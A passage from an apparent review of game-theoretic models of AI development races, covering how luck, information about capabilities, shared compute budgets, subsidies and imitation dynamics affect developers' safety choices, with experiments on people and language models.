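Finally, the model counts only the winner's precautions. A second team that takes none adds to the danger only by putting pressure on the leader. But a losing team may run dangerous tests before the race is over. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, and find that the risk rises, because part of each team's safety effort now makes a rival's victory safer, and an enemy has little reason to provide that benefit. With two teams, maximum enmity, no luck, no knowledge of capabilities and both teams' precautions counting equally, their formula gives a risk of 0.75 at μ = 1, compared with 0.50 in the original model, and 0.50 at μ = 2, compared with zero.

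## Adding luck: how decisively a lead wins the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a team just behind its rival can go from certain defeat to certain victory by being slightly less careful. The 2018 forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* compares this jump to a cliff and argues that it causes the race to the bottom. If luck also affects who wins, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning only slightly, which may not be worth the danger.

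Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the two-team version of the model. A team's score is still its capability minus its level of safety, s, which runs from 0 to 1, and capabilities are still random draws between 0 and μ. But team A now wins with probability

exp(mA) / (exp(mA) + exp(mB)),

where A and B are the two scores, exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Only the difference between the scores matters. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the rule becomes that of the 2013 model. In between, a team that is 0.1 ahead wins 60% of the time at m = 4, 67% at m = 7 and 88% at m = 20. Even m = 4 is fairly decisive, because a team with no precautions beats an equally capable, fully safe rival 98% of the time.

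Gan uses the same kind of rule but measures the lead in months, so the two decisiveness figures are not comparable. Roussel and colleagues also use this kind of rule, but with an uncertainty term that has the opposite effect to m.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same paper, links how decisive a lead is to how well developers know the route to the technology. If they only need to run known algorithms with more computing power, a lead is likely to be decisive. If they still have to find the right idea among many, luck matters more.

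Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the critical mass of uranium for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take, and it then greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in m, which their model keeps fixed.

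### When teams know no capabilities

As in the 2013 model, a team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely (where e is enmity), and 0 if there is a disaster. In the basic version, only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster.

If neither team knows any capability, both choose the same s, and each again weighs the gain from a small cut in safety against the extra risk. Luck reduces the effect of the cut on a team's chance of winning to a fraction q of what it would otherwise be, where q is the probability that a random capability plus luck still lies between 0 and μ. (Luck here means the difference between the two teams' luck, which shrinks as m rises.) The gain and the risk balance when

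s = μ/(2eq),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Without luck, q is 1 and the formula is the one from 2013. More luck means a smaller q and safer teams. In the paper's main example, μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9. At m = 7, q is 0.86 and both teams choose a safety level of 0.93. Below about m = 4.8, they take full precautions.

### Far apart or close together

When both capabilities are public, everything depends on the gap between them. The equilibrium conditions give these results for m = 7 and enmity of 0.9:

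- Two equal teams each choose a safety level of 0.32, so the risk of disaster is 68%.
- If one team is 0.64 ahead, it chooses 0.70 and its rival 0.25. The leader wins 79% of the time, and the risk is 39%.
- If one team is 1.2 ahead, it takes full precautions, and the risk is 3%.

Revealing capabilities can therefore make teams either more careful or less careful. If they learn that they are far apart, the leader can be careful and the follower has little chance of catching up. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks without knowing whether its rival is weak too.

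Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. The Soviet Union might have prevented that build-up by credibly disclosing how few missiles it had. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and it sped up its satellite programme. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they show how hard the two states competed rather than how much safety they gave up.

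The main question is which effect is larger on average. For the main example, the probabilities of disaster are:

| Teams know | m = 4 | m = 7 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Only their own | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The top row follows from the formula above and the last column from the 2013 formulas. The other four figures come from Emery-Xu and colleagues. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge at m = 4 and more dangerous at m = 7, with the switch at about m = 6. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge is safer unless decisiveness is high. They argue that as luck becomes more important, teams that know they are close to each other increase their caution faster than teams that know only their own capability.

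The 2013 warning about public knowledge would then apply only to highly decisive races. But the example is an odd test of that warning, because without luck its values of μ and enmity make private knowledge almost exactly as dangerous as public knowledge.

These results are only partly proved. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove in general that when capabilities are unknown or private, risk rises with decisiveness unless risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher with no luck than with pure luck. In their simulations of this case, risk rises steeply with decisiveness, then falls slightly once m exceeds 20.

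The 2022 draft also has a proposition that ignorance of all capabilities is at least as safe as public knowledge. Its support is a set of plots for m between 0 and 20, with three levels of enmity at μ = 1.44 and three values of μ from 0.01 to 25 at an enmity of 0.9. The proof of the reversal is the single numerical example in the table. (The draft gives its enmity as 0.2, but the figures match 0.9.)

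### A problem with the private-information formula

The reversal depends on the formula for private knowledge. If F(c) is the probability that a random capability plus luck is below c, the formula sets the safety of a team with capability x at

s = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ,

where the integral covers all values of c up to x, and s cannot exceed 1.

This formula fails a simple check. If μ is close to zero, both teams have practically the same capability and know it, so all three cases should give the same level of safety. At maximum enmity, the formulas for unknown and public capabilities both give 2/m, which is 0.5 at m = 4, but the private formula gives 1.39/m, or about 0.35. A safety level of 0.35 cannot be an equilibrium, because one team could raise its expected payoff from 0.175 to 0.181 by increasing its safety to 0.45 while the other stayed at 0.35.

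The error seems to arise because the draft's proof adds luck to the rival's capability and then lets the rival choose its safety as if it knew the total. Without luck, this step causes no error, so the formula still agrees with the 2013 model in that case.

For the same μ and enmity, solving the private case numerically from the payoffs and the logistic rule gives a risk of about 0.23 at m = 4 and 0.37 at m = 7. The risks with public knowledge are higher, at 0.31 and 0.47, so the reversal disappears. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not report this calculation, which covers only one combination of μ and enmity. Public knowledge may still be safer for other combinations, as it is in the 2013 model when μ is small and enmity is below its maximum.

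Private knowledge does better here partly because not knowing a rival's capability has a similar effect to luck, as *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* points out. If a team doesn't know how close its rival is, it can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, so the cut is worth less.

The paper's advice to reveal capabilities early in a race, when luck matters most, therefore has less support than it appears to. In the example, disclosure is harmless only when decisiveness is very low (m below about 1.3), where teams take full precautions whatever they know. The conclusion that luck makes races safer does not depend on the faulty formula. With public knowledge, the risk falls from 0.49 without luck to 0.31 at m = 4, and the corrected private risks fall even further. Races also remain safest at both values of m when teams know nothing about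 any team's capability.

### When the loser can cause a disaster

The protection that luck gives is much weaker if the loser's precautions matter too. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be γ times the winner's safety plus 1 − γ times the loser's, with γ between 0.5 and 1. When teams know no capabilities, this multiplies the safety level in the earlier formula by

γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e).

With enmity of 0.9 and equal weights for winner and loser, the multiplier is 0.55. In the main example, the risk then rises from 0.01 to 0.46 at m = 5 and from 0.11 to 0.51 at m = 10.

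Teams take less care when part of their effort only protects a rival, and losers tend to be the weaker teams, which are less careful anyway. In a forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager say that weak teams do become more careful when their choices matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset the added risk. For public capabilities, they rely on simulations at m = 5 and m = 10, in which risk rises steadily as the loser's share grows to one half. When they gave the loser more than half the weight, the pattern for public capabilities reversed. They consider that case unrealistic because a developer that never completes the technology is unlikely to add more risk than the one that does.

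The parameter γ does not represent developers sharing safety research, although the summary calls it a "safety-sharing" parameter. Sharing safety knowledge appears only as a policy suggestion for high-capability developers in races where losers can cause a disaster. In a separate paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether sharing technology could work as it did under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which nuclear states shared civilian technology with states that promised not to seek weapons.

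### Enmity and the cost of disaster

Lower enmity reduces the risk in all three information cases, and a small reduction in enmity helps more when luck affects who wins. Two teams that know they are equal each choose a safety level of 2/(em). At m = 5, they choose 0.5 if enmity is 0.8, and full safety if it is 0.4 or less. Without luck, they take no precautions unless enmity is zero. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the risk against enmity for public capabilities at μ = 0.72 and find the same pattern. When a race is highly decisive, or when the loser's safety counts almost as much as the winner's, the risk can approach its maximum while enmity is still low.

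They also let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and suggest that democracies may mind it more than autocracies. Expected safety is higher when states mind disaster more on average. A state that minds disaster less also makes its rival less careful, because the rival has to respond to the first state's speed.

### Luck and the price of safety

Luck changes the effects of capability growth and of reducing how much safety lowers a team's score. These results follow from the formulas, although Emery-Xu and colleagues do not state them. If full safety lowers a team's score by k points instead of one, μ/k replaces μ, as in the 2013 model, and mk replaces m. Lowering k therefore has two benefits, making differences in capability matter more and making the race less decisive. For two equal teams with public capabilities, halving k doubles the level of safety until both are fully safe.

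In the 2013 model, the risk does not change if every capability and the price of safety double together. Once luck is added, the same change is equivalent to doubling m, because the scores spread out while luck stays the same size. That usually makes the race more dangerous, so growth in capability could increase the risk even if the price of safety only kept pace.

All of this assumes that each extra unit of safety lowers the score by the same amount. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive in an August 2023 version of the paper and cite work by Trager and others in which the trade-off can be curved. In that work, states choose more safety when the trade-off is more concave.

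## Safety and speed paid for from one budget

In the 2013 model and the version with luck, the modeller sets how much safety lowers a team's score. For a company, the trade-off usually comes from a budget, because chips, money and staff that go to safety cannot be used to make its systems better. Researchers can use a model that includes the budget to study what happens when chips get cheaper, or when more companies share the same supply.

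*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that hits everyone. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of disaster. Firms expect to gain from reaching AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In a larger market, they expect a loss but race anyway.

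### An example with a fixed pool

The following example produces the same pattern, though it is not theirs. Suppose *n* identical firms share a pool of resources equally. If the whole pool went to speed, AGI would arrive after 20 months on average (a rate of 0.6 a year). Each firm puts a fraction *a* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety, and the winner's *a* is also the probability that its AGI causes a disaster. A firm's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if a rival does, and −1 if there is a disaster. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

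A firm that speeds up slightly brings AGI forward, takes some of its rivals' chance of winning and makes its own AGI more dangerous. These effects balance when

0.1m/(0.1 + 0.6a) + (n − 1)(1 − a)/n = 2a,

where m = (1 − a)/n − a is a firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives, before anyone knows who has won. The first term is the value of earlier arrival and the second is the value of beating a rival. The right side is the cost of the extra risk, which has a factor of 2 because a winner that causes a disaster loses the prize and another 1 besides.

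| Firms | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI | Expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 10.0 years | 0.67 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 22.7% | 7.3 years | 0.16 | 21.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 6.7 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 6.1 years | −0.15 | 28.1% |

A single firm has no rivals to beat, so the second term is zero and the firm hurries only because it discounts future payoffs. As the pool is split among more firms, beating rivals becomes a larger part of what each firm gains from speed.

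The critical number in this example is three. With six firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the other five carried on would lower its expected discounted payoff from −0.095 to −0.158, because it would still face the disaster and could no longer win. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). If each firm's loss from a disaster were D times the prize, the critical number would be 2 + 1/D, so even three firms would exceed it when the loss is much larger than the prize.

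With two or more firms, doubling every firm's resources roughly halves the wait for AGI, but it lowers risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises risk when it is above. Two firms expect to gain from AGI and are impatient for it. More resources bring it closer anyway, so they have less reason to hurry and spend a larger share on safety. Six firms expect to lose from AGI, so they value delay. When AGI is close in any case, holding back delays it less, so they spend a larger share on speed.

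Risk changes little with the firms' resources here, staying between 20% and 25% with two firms and between 25% and 29% with six, so limiting those resources would mostly delay the outcome. The sign change also assumes that risk depends on how firms split their resources between safety and speed. If it depended on the absolute amount of safety work, more resources could make even a crowded race safer.

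Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power can backfire when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for each. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to be more careful, because its rivals then slow down too. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending 20% of its budget on speed, the other cuts its share from 22.7% to 22.2%, and both are better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

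### More rivals and less recklessness

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, gives the opposite result about the number of rivals. In its model, restraint costs no money but weakens a player's technology. Each player chooses how much freedom to give its technology, and a disaster strikes if the most reckless player crosses an unknown threshold. The others have no reason to be more careful than that player, since they would lose strength without making anyone safer. All players therefore choose the same level of freedom, which depends only on how much the keenest player wants to win.

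Two players are more reckless than one, but adding more players beyond two makes the race safer. Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster, risk rises in proportion to freedom, and a small advantage in strength is very decisive. Polborn's formula then gives a risk of 42% with two players, 32% with five and 21% with ten. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible.

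The fixed-pool example reverses in the same way if the least careful firm, rather than the winner, determines the risk. In the safest equilibrium, the risk is then 17% with one firm, 18% with two, 16% with three and 11% with six. When only the winner can cause a disaster, a firm's own carelessness matters to it only if it wins, which becomes less likely as rivals enter. When any firm can cause one, a firm's carelessness endangers it whoever wins, and a little extra speed improves its chances less if it has many rivals. Whether a regulator should want fewer AI companies may therefore depend on whether only the winner or any company in the race could cause a disaster.

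### When firms buy their computing power

A firm may also be able to buy more resources. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, firms buy computing power at a market price and divide it between safety and performance. A firm's chance of winning is its performance divided by everyone's total. If S is the compute it uses for safety and P the compute it uses for performance, then

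performance = B × P^β

odds of avoiding disaster = A × S^α / performance^θ.

A and B are the productivities of the two kinds of research, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. If θ is negative, performance and safety are complements, and a more capable system is also easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they drive well and are safe.

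For two identical firms, they find that a higher compute price lowers the risk if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that cheap chips lead a firm to use four times as much compute for each purpose. The odds of avoiding disaster double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1 and halve if θ is 2. In the last case the firm's systems improve faster than its ability to make them safe, so expensive chips are safer. (A sentence in the paper's introduction gives the condition the wrong way round, but the formal claim and the figure agree with this calculation.)

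Nobody knows which side of the threshold AI is on. Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Bai and others in which, as language models grew, their helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates. This is weak evidence about the disasters in the race model, since declining harmful requests is a different problem from controlling a system more capable than its developers.

They also consider subsidies that lower the price for one firm. A large enough subsidy can bring the risk as close to zero as desired, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can afford to be careful. This result assumes that better performance is valuable only as a way to win. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because the laggard cuts safety to catch up.

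If one firm is better at improving performance and θ is fairly high, subsidising that firm is safer than subsidising its weaker rival. At still higher values of θ, subsidising neither is safest. Subsidising the firm that worries more about disaster can also backfire, because its rival then takes more risk to keep up, whereas the worried firm would give up less safety if the rival were subsidised instead. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the worried firm is the better choice if its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort.

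Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by solving the model numerically for many combinations of inputs, but did not prove them in general. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen advises that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

### When cheaper safety makes firms go faster

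If safety research becomes more productive, a firm can keep its performance the same and be safer, or it can use some of the improvement to go faster. The second response is called offsetting, or risk compensation, and it also occurs when people with seat belts drive less carefully. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) lets users explore offsetting in AI races. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the tool, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, even if every developer learns of it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies related choices by rival states.

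The table uses Jensen and colleagues' formulas to calculate how much of the benefit can disappear, which they do not report themselves. It assumes two identical firms, with α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and the harm to each firm equals the value of the prize. In each row, safety research is three times as productive as in the row before.

| Productivity of safety research | Share of compute used for performance | Risk of disaster | Risk if firms had not reacted to the latest improvement |
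|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 24.9% | – |
| 3 | 4% | 23.9% | 9.9% |
| 9 | 20% | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| 27 | 46% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| 81 | 69% | 7.7% | 4.9% |

The first improvement could have cut the risk by 15 percentage points but cuts it by only one, because the firms use it to make their systems perform 2.8 times as well. The last improvement achieves about two thirds of its possible reduction in risk, because by then the firms already use so much of their compute for performance that they gain less by moving more of it there.

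Modeling Cooperation describes a similar pattern with a performance boundary, beyond which better performance is too expensive to be worth pursuing. Firms far from the boundary may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, but firms already at it can only become safer. Safety research may help most when developers care little about safety, because such developers are already going as fast as they can. If the research also leads to more capable systems, it moves the boundary, and firms again offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk. A safety improvement can raise total risk, but only if it works equally at every level of performance and the race has a particular rule for choosing the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this unlikely in practice.

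In the 2013 model, by contrast, when safety precautions slow teams less, teams at first become safer without going faster. The models differ in how such improvements change the extra danger of going a little faster. In the 2013 model, when precautions slow teams less, teams must give up more safety for each gain in speed, which discourages haste. In Jensen and colleagues' model, better safety research makes a given increase in performance less dangerous, which encourages teams to pursue it. Predicting whether teams will offset a safety breakthrough by going faster would require knowing how it changes the danger of the next increase in speed, as well as how much safer it makes today's systems.

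### A fixed pool, a market price or complements

The same formulas make it possible to compare the cost assumptions directly. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and safety research becomes three times as productive. If firms did not react, the risk would fall to 7.7%. With two firms that do react, it falls to:

| | Fixed pool of compute | Compute bought at a market price |
|---|---|---|
| Performance makes safety harder (θ = 1) | 13.4% | 13.4% |
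| Performance does not affect safety (θ = 0) | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| Performance makes safety easier (θ = −1) | 8.7% | 10.4% |

How performance affects safety matters more here than how firms pay for compute. In the patent races, by contrast, changing the payment rule could reverse a result. In the top row, the payment rule makes no difference because the risk depends only on how firms split their compute. In the bottom row, firms that buy compute respond by buying less for both safety and performance. Firms with a fixed pool move some of it from safety to performance, and the better performance makes up for part of the lost safety work.

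All of these models leave out a third use of compute, serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers a single company that could take extra compute for safety from its customers instead of from capability research, so that more capable systems arrive on the same dates as before. In the main scenario, taking this compute mostly early in the takeoff period lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during that period. Because a regulator sets the allocation, the result does not show that competing companies would choose it.

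How AI companies describe themselves partly supports the assumption of a single budget. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool". The company divides this pool between serving customers, its own internal needs, and researching and building new models. Anthropic also warns there that dedicated infrastructure may suit it poorly if its needs change, so moving compute between uses may be harder than these models assume.

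## Repeated races between safe and unsafe developers, with tests on people and language models

In the models so far, each developer works out its best choice from what it knows. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) instead use evolutionary game theory, in which developers copy whoever earns more. They conclude that safety rules help in a short race only when the chance of disaster is in a middle range, and that in a long race regulators may need to encourage risk. Two experiments from 2026 put people and language models into a version of this race, and most of them did not behave as the theory predicts.

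### Copying whoever earns more

Two developers each need W rounds of work to finish. In the simplest version, a developer either always follows safety procedures or always skips them. A safe developer pays a cost c each round. An unsafe one pays nothing and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. Each round, the two share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe developer has a disaster with probability p and loses everything. In any round, customers may also find out that a developer is unsafe, and it then sells nothing that round. In the main example, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000.

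The simulation has 100 developers, who race in pairs. From time to time one of them compares its average earnings with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × difference in earnings)).

At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 more per round than its own, and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less. A higher β makes copying depend more on earnings. Developers also occasionally switch strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

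### When safety pays and when it spreads

In a short race the prize is worth far more per round than the market, so the market can be left out. Han and colleagues count earnings per round, which gives:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)sB/W | (1 − p)sB/(2W) |

If everyone is safe, each developer earns B/(2W). If everyone is unsafe, each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Universal safety is therefore better for developers when (1 − p)s is below 1, or

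p > 1 − 1/s.

That does not mean safety will spread. In a large population, copying favours whichever strategy earns more when half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer then gets half the prize in half of its races and nothing in the rest. An unsafe one gets the whole prize in half of its races and half the prize in the others, unless disaster strikes, and it finishes sooner. Safety earns more when 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)(s + s/2), or

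p > 1 − 1/(3s).

With s = 1.5, safety is better for everyone above a disaster chance of 0.33 but spreads only above 0.78. Putting market income back into the payoffs barely changes these thresholds, which are 0.33 and 0.77 for a race of 100 rounds with a 50% chance per round of being found out. In the simulations, unsafe developers dominate at p = 0.6 and safe ones at p = 0.9, which is consistent with these results.

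The same payoffs can produce a stag hunt. It is a Nash equilibrium for both developers to be safe once p exceeds 0.67, and for both to be unsafe at any p below 1, because a safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival. When p is between 0.67 and 0.78, either outcome could last, but copying leads to the unsafe one.

Average earnings per round in the 100-round race show where a rule requiring safety would help:

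| Chance of disaster | If everyone is safe | If everyone is unsafe | What spreads without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 69 | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | Unsafe |
| 0.9 | 51 | 8 | Safe |

At 0.6, the rule raises earnings from 31 to 51. At 0.9, developers act safely even without the rule. At 0.1, which is in the range Han and colleagues call the innovation zone, the rule lowers each developer's earnings by 18 per round, the harm they warn about.

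### How much the innovation zone depends on the accounting

"Welfare" in this model means the average earnings of developers. It leaves out customers and anyone else a disaster might hurt, so a low chance of disaster could still justify a rule.

The innovation zone also comes almost entirely from counting earnings per round. A developer who finishes in two thirds of the time gets 50% more per round, as if it could start another equally valuable race at once. If developers cared about the total prize instead, two unsafe developers would split the same B as two safe ones and also risk losing it, so universal safety would be better at any chance of disaster. Discounting gives speed some value, but much less. At the rate in Gan's model, finishing a three-year race a year early is worth about 3%, so safety would be better for everyone above a disaster chance of about 0.03 rather than 0.33. (Han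 and colleagues do not report these variations, which follow from their payoffs.)

The threshold of 0.78 also depends on the assumption that the fastest developer always wins. Even if skipping safety saved almost no time, unsafe play would spread at any p below 0.67, because a developer with the smallest lead wins the whole prize. The threshold also assumes that nobody gets the prize after a disaster, although the disaster ruins only the developer that caused it. If the careful rival won the prize in that case, safe play would spread at any p above 0.54.

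Han and colleagues find that a short race has the same thresholds when disaster also hits the careful rival. But that rival has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and later models that build on them, by contrast, the loser of a safe race usually keeps something of value.

More developers widen the range in which rules help. With N developers, safety is better for everyone above the same 1 − 1/s, but it spreads only above

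1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

With five developers, this is 0.94. A safe developer shares in the prize only if all its rivals are safe too, which becomes less likely as the number of rivals grows.

### A long race

When W is very large, the prize adds almost nothing per round and developers earn nearly all their income from the market. In the main example, the prize and the market are worth the same per round when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. Faster growth in capability would shorten the race and make the prize matter more.

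If customers never detect unsafe work, two safe developers in a very long race earn b/2 − c = 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p) each. Safety is therefore better for everyone when p is above 2c/b, or 0.5. The speed gain doesn't affect this threshold, because two equally fast developers split the market evenly. In a short race, the cost c didn't affect the threshold, so research that makes safety cheaper without making it quicker would change it only in races where the market matters.

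Whether safety spreads now depends on what developers can see. If they cannot react to each other, safe play spreads only when p is above 0.64. Han and colleagues also include a conditionally safe strategy, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. In a short race this makes no difference, because an unsafe rival has gained a decisive lead by the time the conditional developer reacts. In a long race the conditional developer loses only one round of income before it matches an unsafe rival, and it stays safe when its rival is also conditional. It does better than an unsafe developer whenever p is above 0.25.

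Between 0.25 and 0.5, developers play safe although they would all earn more by skipping precautions. Han and colleagues say regulators should encourage risk in this range. However, their payoff table omits the conditional developer's risk of disaster when it races an unsafe rival, although that developer is then unsafe in every round but the first. They themselves describe a developer's risk as rising with its share of unsafe rounds. Including that risk in the table would raise the 0.25 to 0.5 and eliminate the range. The range also disappears in their variant where a disaster wipes out the rival's earnings as well.

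The reversal has better support when customers often detect unsafe work. With a 40% chance of detection per round, even developers who are always safe do better than unsafe ones above p = 0.18, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever customers catch its unsafe rival. Two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones up to p = 0.40. The advice to encourage risk between p = 0.18 and p = 0.40 is still based only on developers' earnings.

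### Unequal networks

In the original simulation, any developer may race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each developer a fixed set of rivals to race and copy. The results hardly change on a grid where everyone has four neighbours, but they change a lot in networks of 1,000 developers where most have a few links and a few hubs have very many. In these networks, unsafe development falls across most of the range in which a short race needs rules, though not when disaster is fairly unlikely. The hubs switch to safe development first, and their neighbours follow.

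The payoffs suggest why. A developer's earnings in this simulation are summed over all its races, so hubs tend to earn the most and others copy them. Being copied lowers an unsafe hub's earnings but raises a safe hub's. At p = 0.6 in the 100-round race, an unsafe hub earns about 60 per round from each safe neighbour, but only 31 once the neighbour has copied it. A safe hub earns 2 per round from an unsafe neighbour, and 51 once that neighbour turns safe.

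The benefit almost disappears when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's earnings by its number of links. The result therefore depends on developers imitating whoever is biggest, regardless of how well it does in each race.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also make some of the best-connected developers permanently safe. In a short race, a small number of them can move much of the network towards safety. In a long race, one such developer at the largest hub is usually enough to make all 1,000 safe, even where unsafe play would earn more. Real AI developers number far fewer than 1,000, and nobody has mapped which of them copy each other's safety practices, so it is unclear whether a regulator could get the same effect by targeting only a few companies.

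### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested a short version of the game on 471 people recruited online, 340 of whom finished. Each played one race against another participant, both acting as companies. In every round, a safe choice moved a player 1 step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

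Only the winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. A player's chance of a setback was their share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each player could see the other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had preregistered the predictions that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90% than at 60% and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

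The difference between the 10% group and the other two groups was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as expected, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

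Payoffs changed far more than behaviour did. Two players who were always unsafe could expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%, while two who were always safe could expect 59 each in every group. Mutual safety earned more points once the maximum risk exceeded 13%. That threshold is well below the 33% in the original short race, mainly because going faster did not shorten the experimental race.

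Always playing safe was still a poor strategy against a clever rival, who could play unsafe once, play safe from then on and win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, this carried only about a 12% risk of a setback. The best responses in that group depended on what the rival did. If players could choose among always safe, always unsafe and two strategies that copy the rival's last move, the only equilibrium at 90% was to start safe and then copy, which leads to safe play throughout.

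### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. In one regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. The size of this effect depends on the method. For a player who had just been safe, an unsafe move by the rival was followed by odds 1.9 times as high in a regression that treated all pairs alike, but only 1.3 times as high in one that gave each pair its own baseline. The smaller effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

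The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players were safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant without an adjustment for each player's opening move. After their own unsafe choice, players who were further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler regression that ignored recent moves when estimating the effect of position also linked being ahead to more unsafe play, partly because people who often choose the faster option tend to end up ahead. All of these results come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance.

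In the 90% group, a player had good reason not to mind being behind. Someone who started safe and then copied an always-unsafe rival would finish half a step behind but face no setback, and could expect 16.6 points, compared with 11.8 for the winner.

In patent-race theory, followers often give up, and *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) finds that a contestant who falls far enough behind becomes completely discouraged. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), a laboratory experiment, a larger head start reduced later bids, but by less than the theory predicts and only when the head start was big enough.

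### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same two-player game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

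The table shows rates of unsafe play by maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round, and the theoretical figures assume that earnings strongly influence which strategies players copy.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary theory | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
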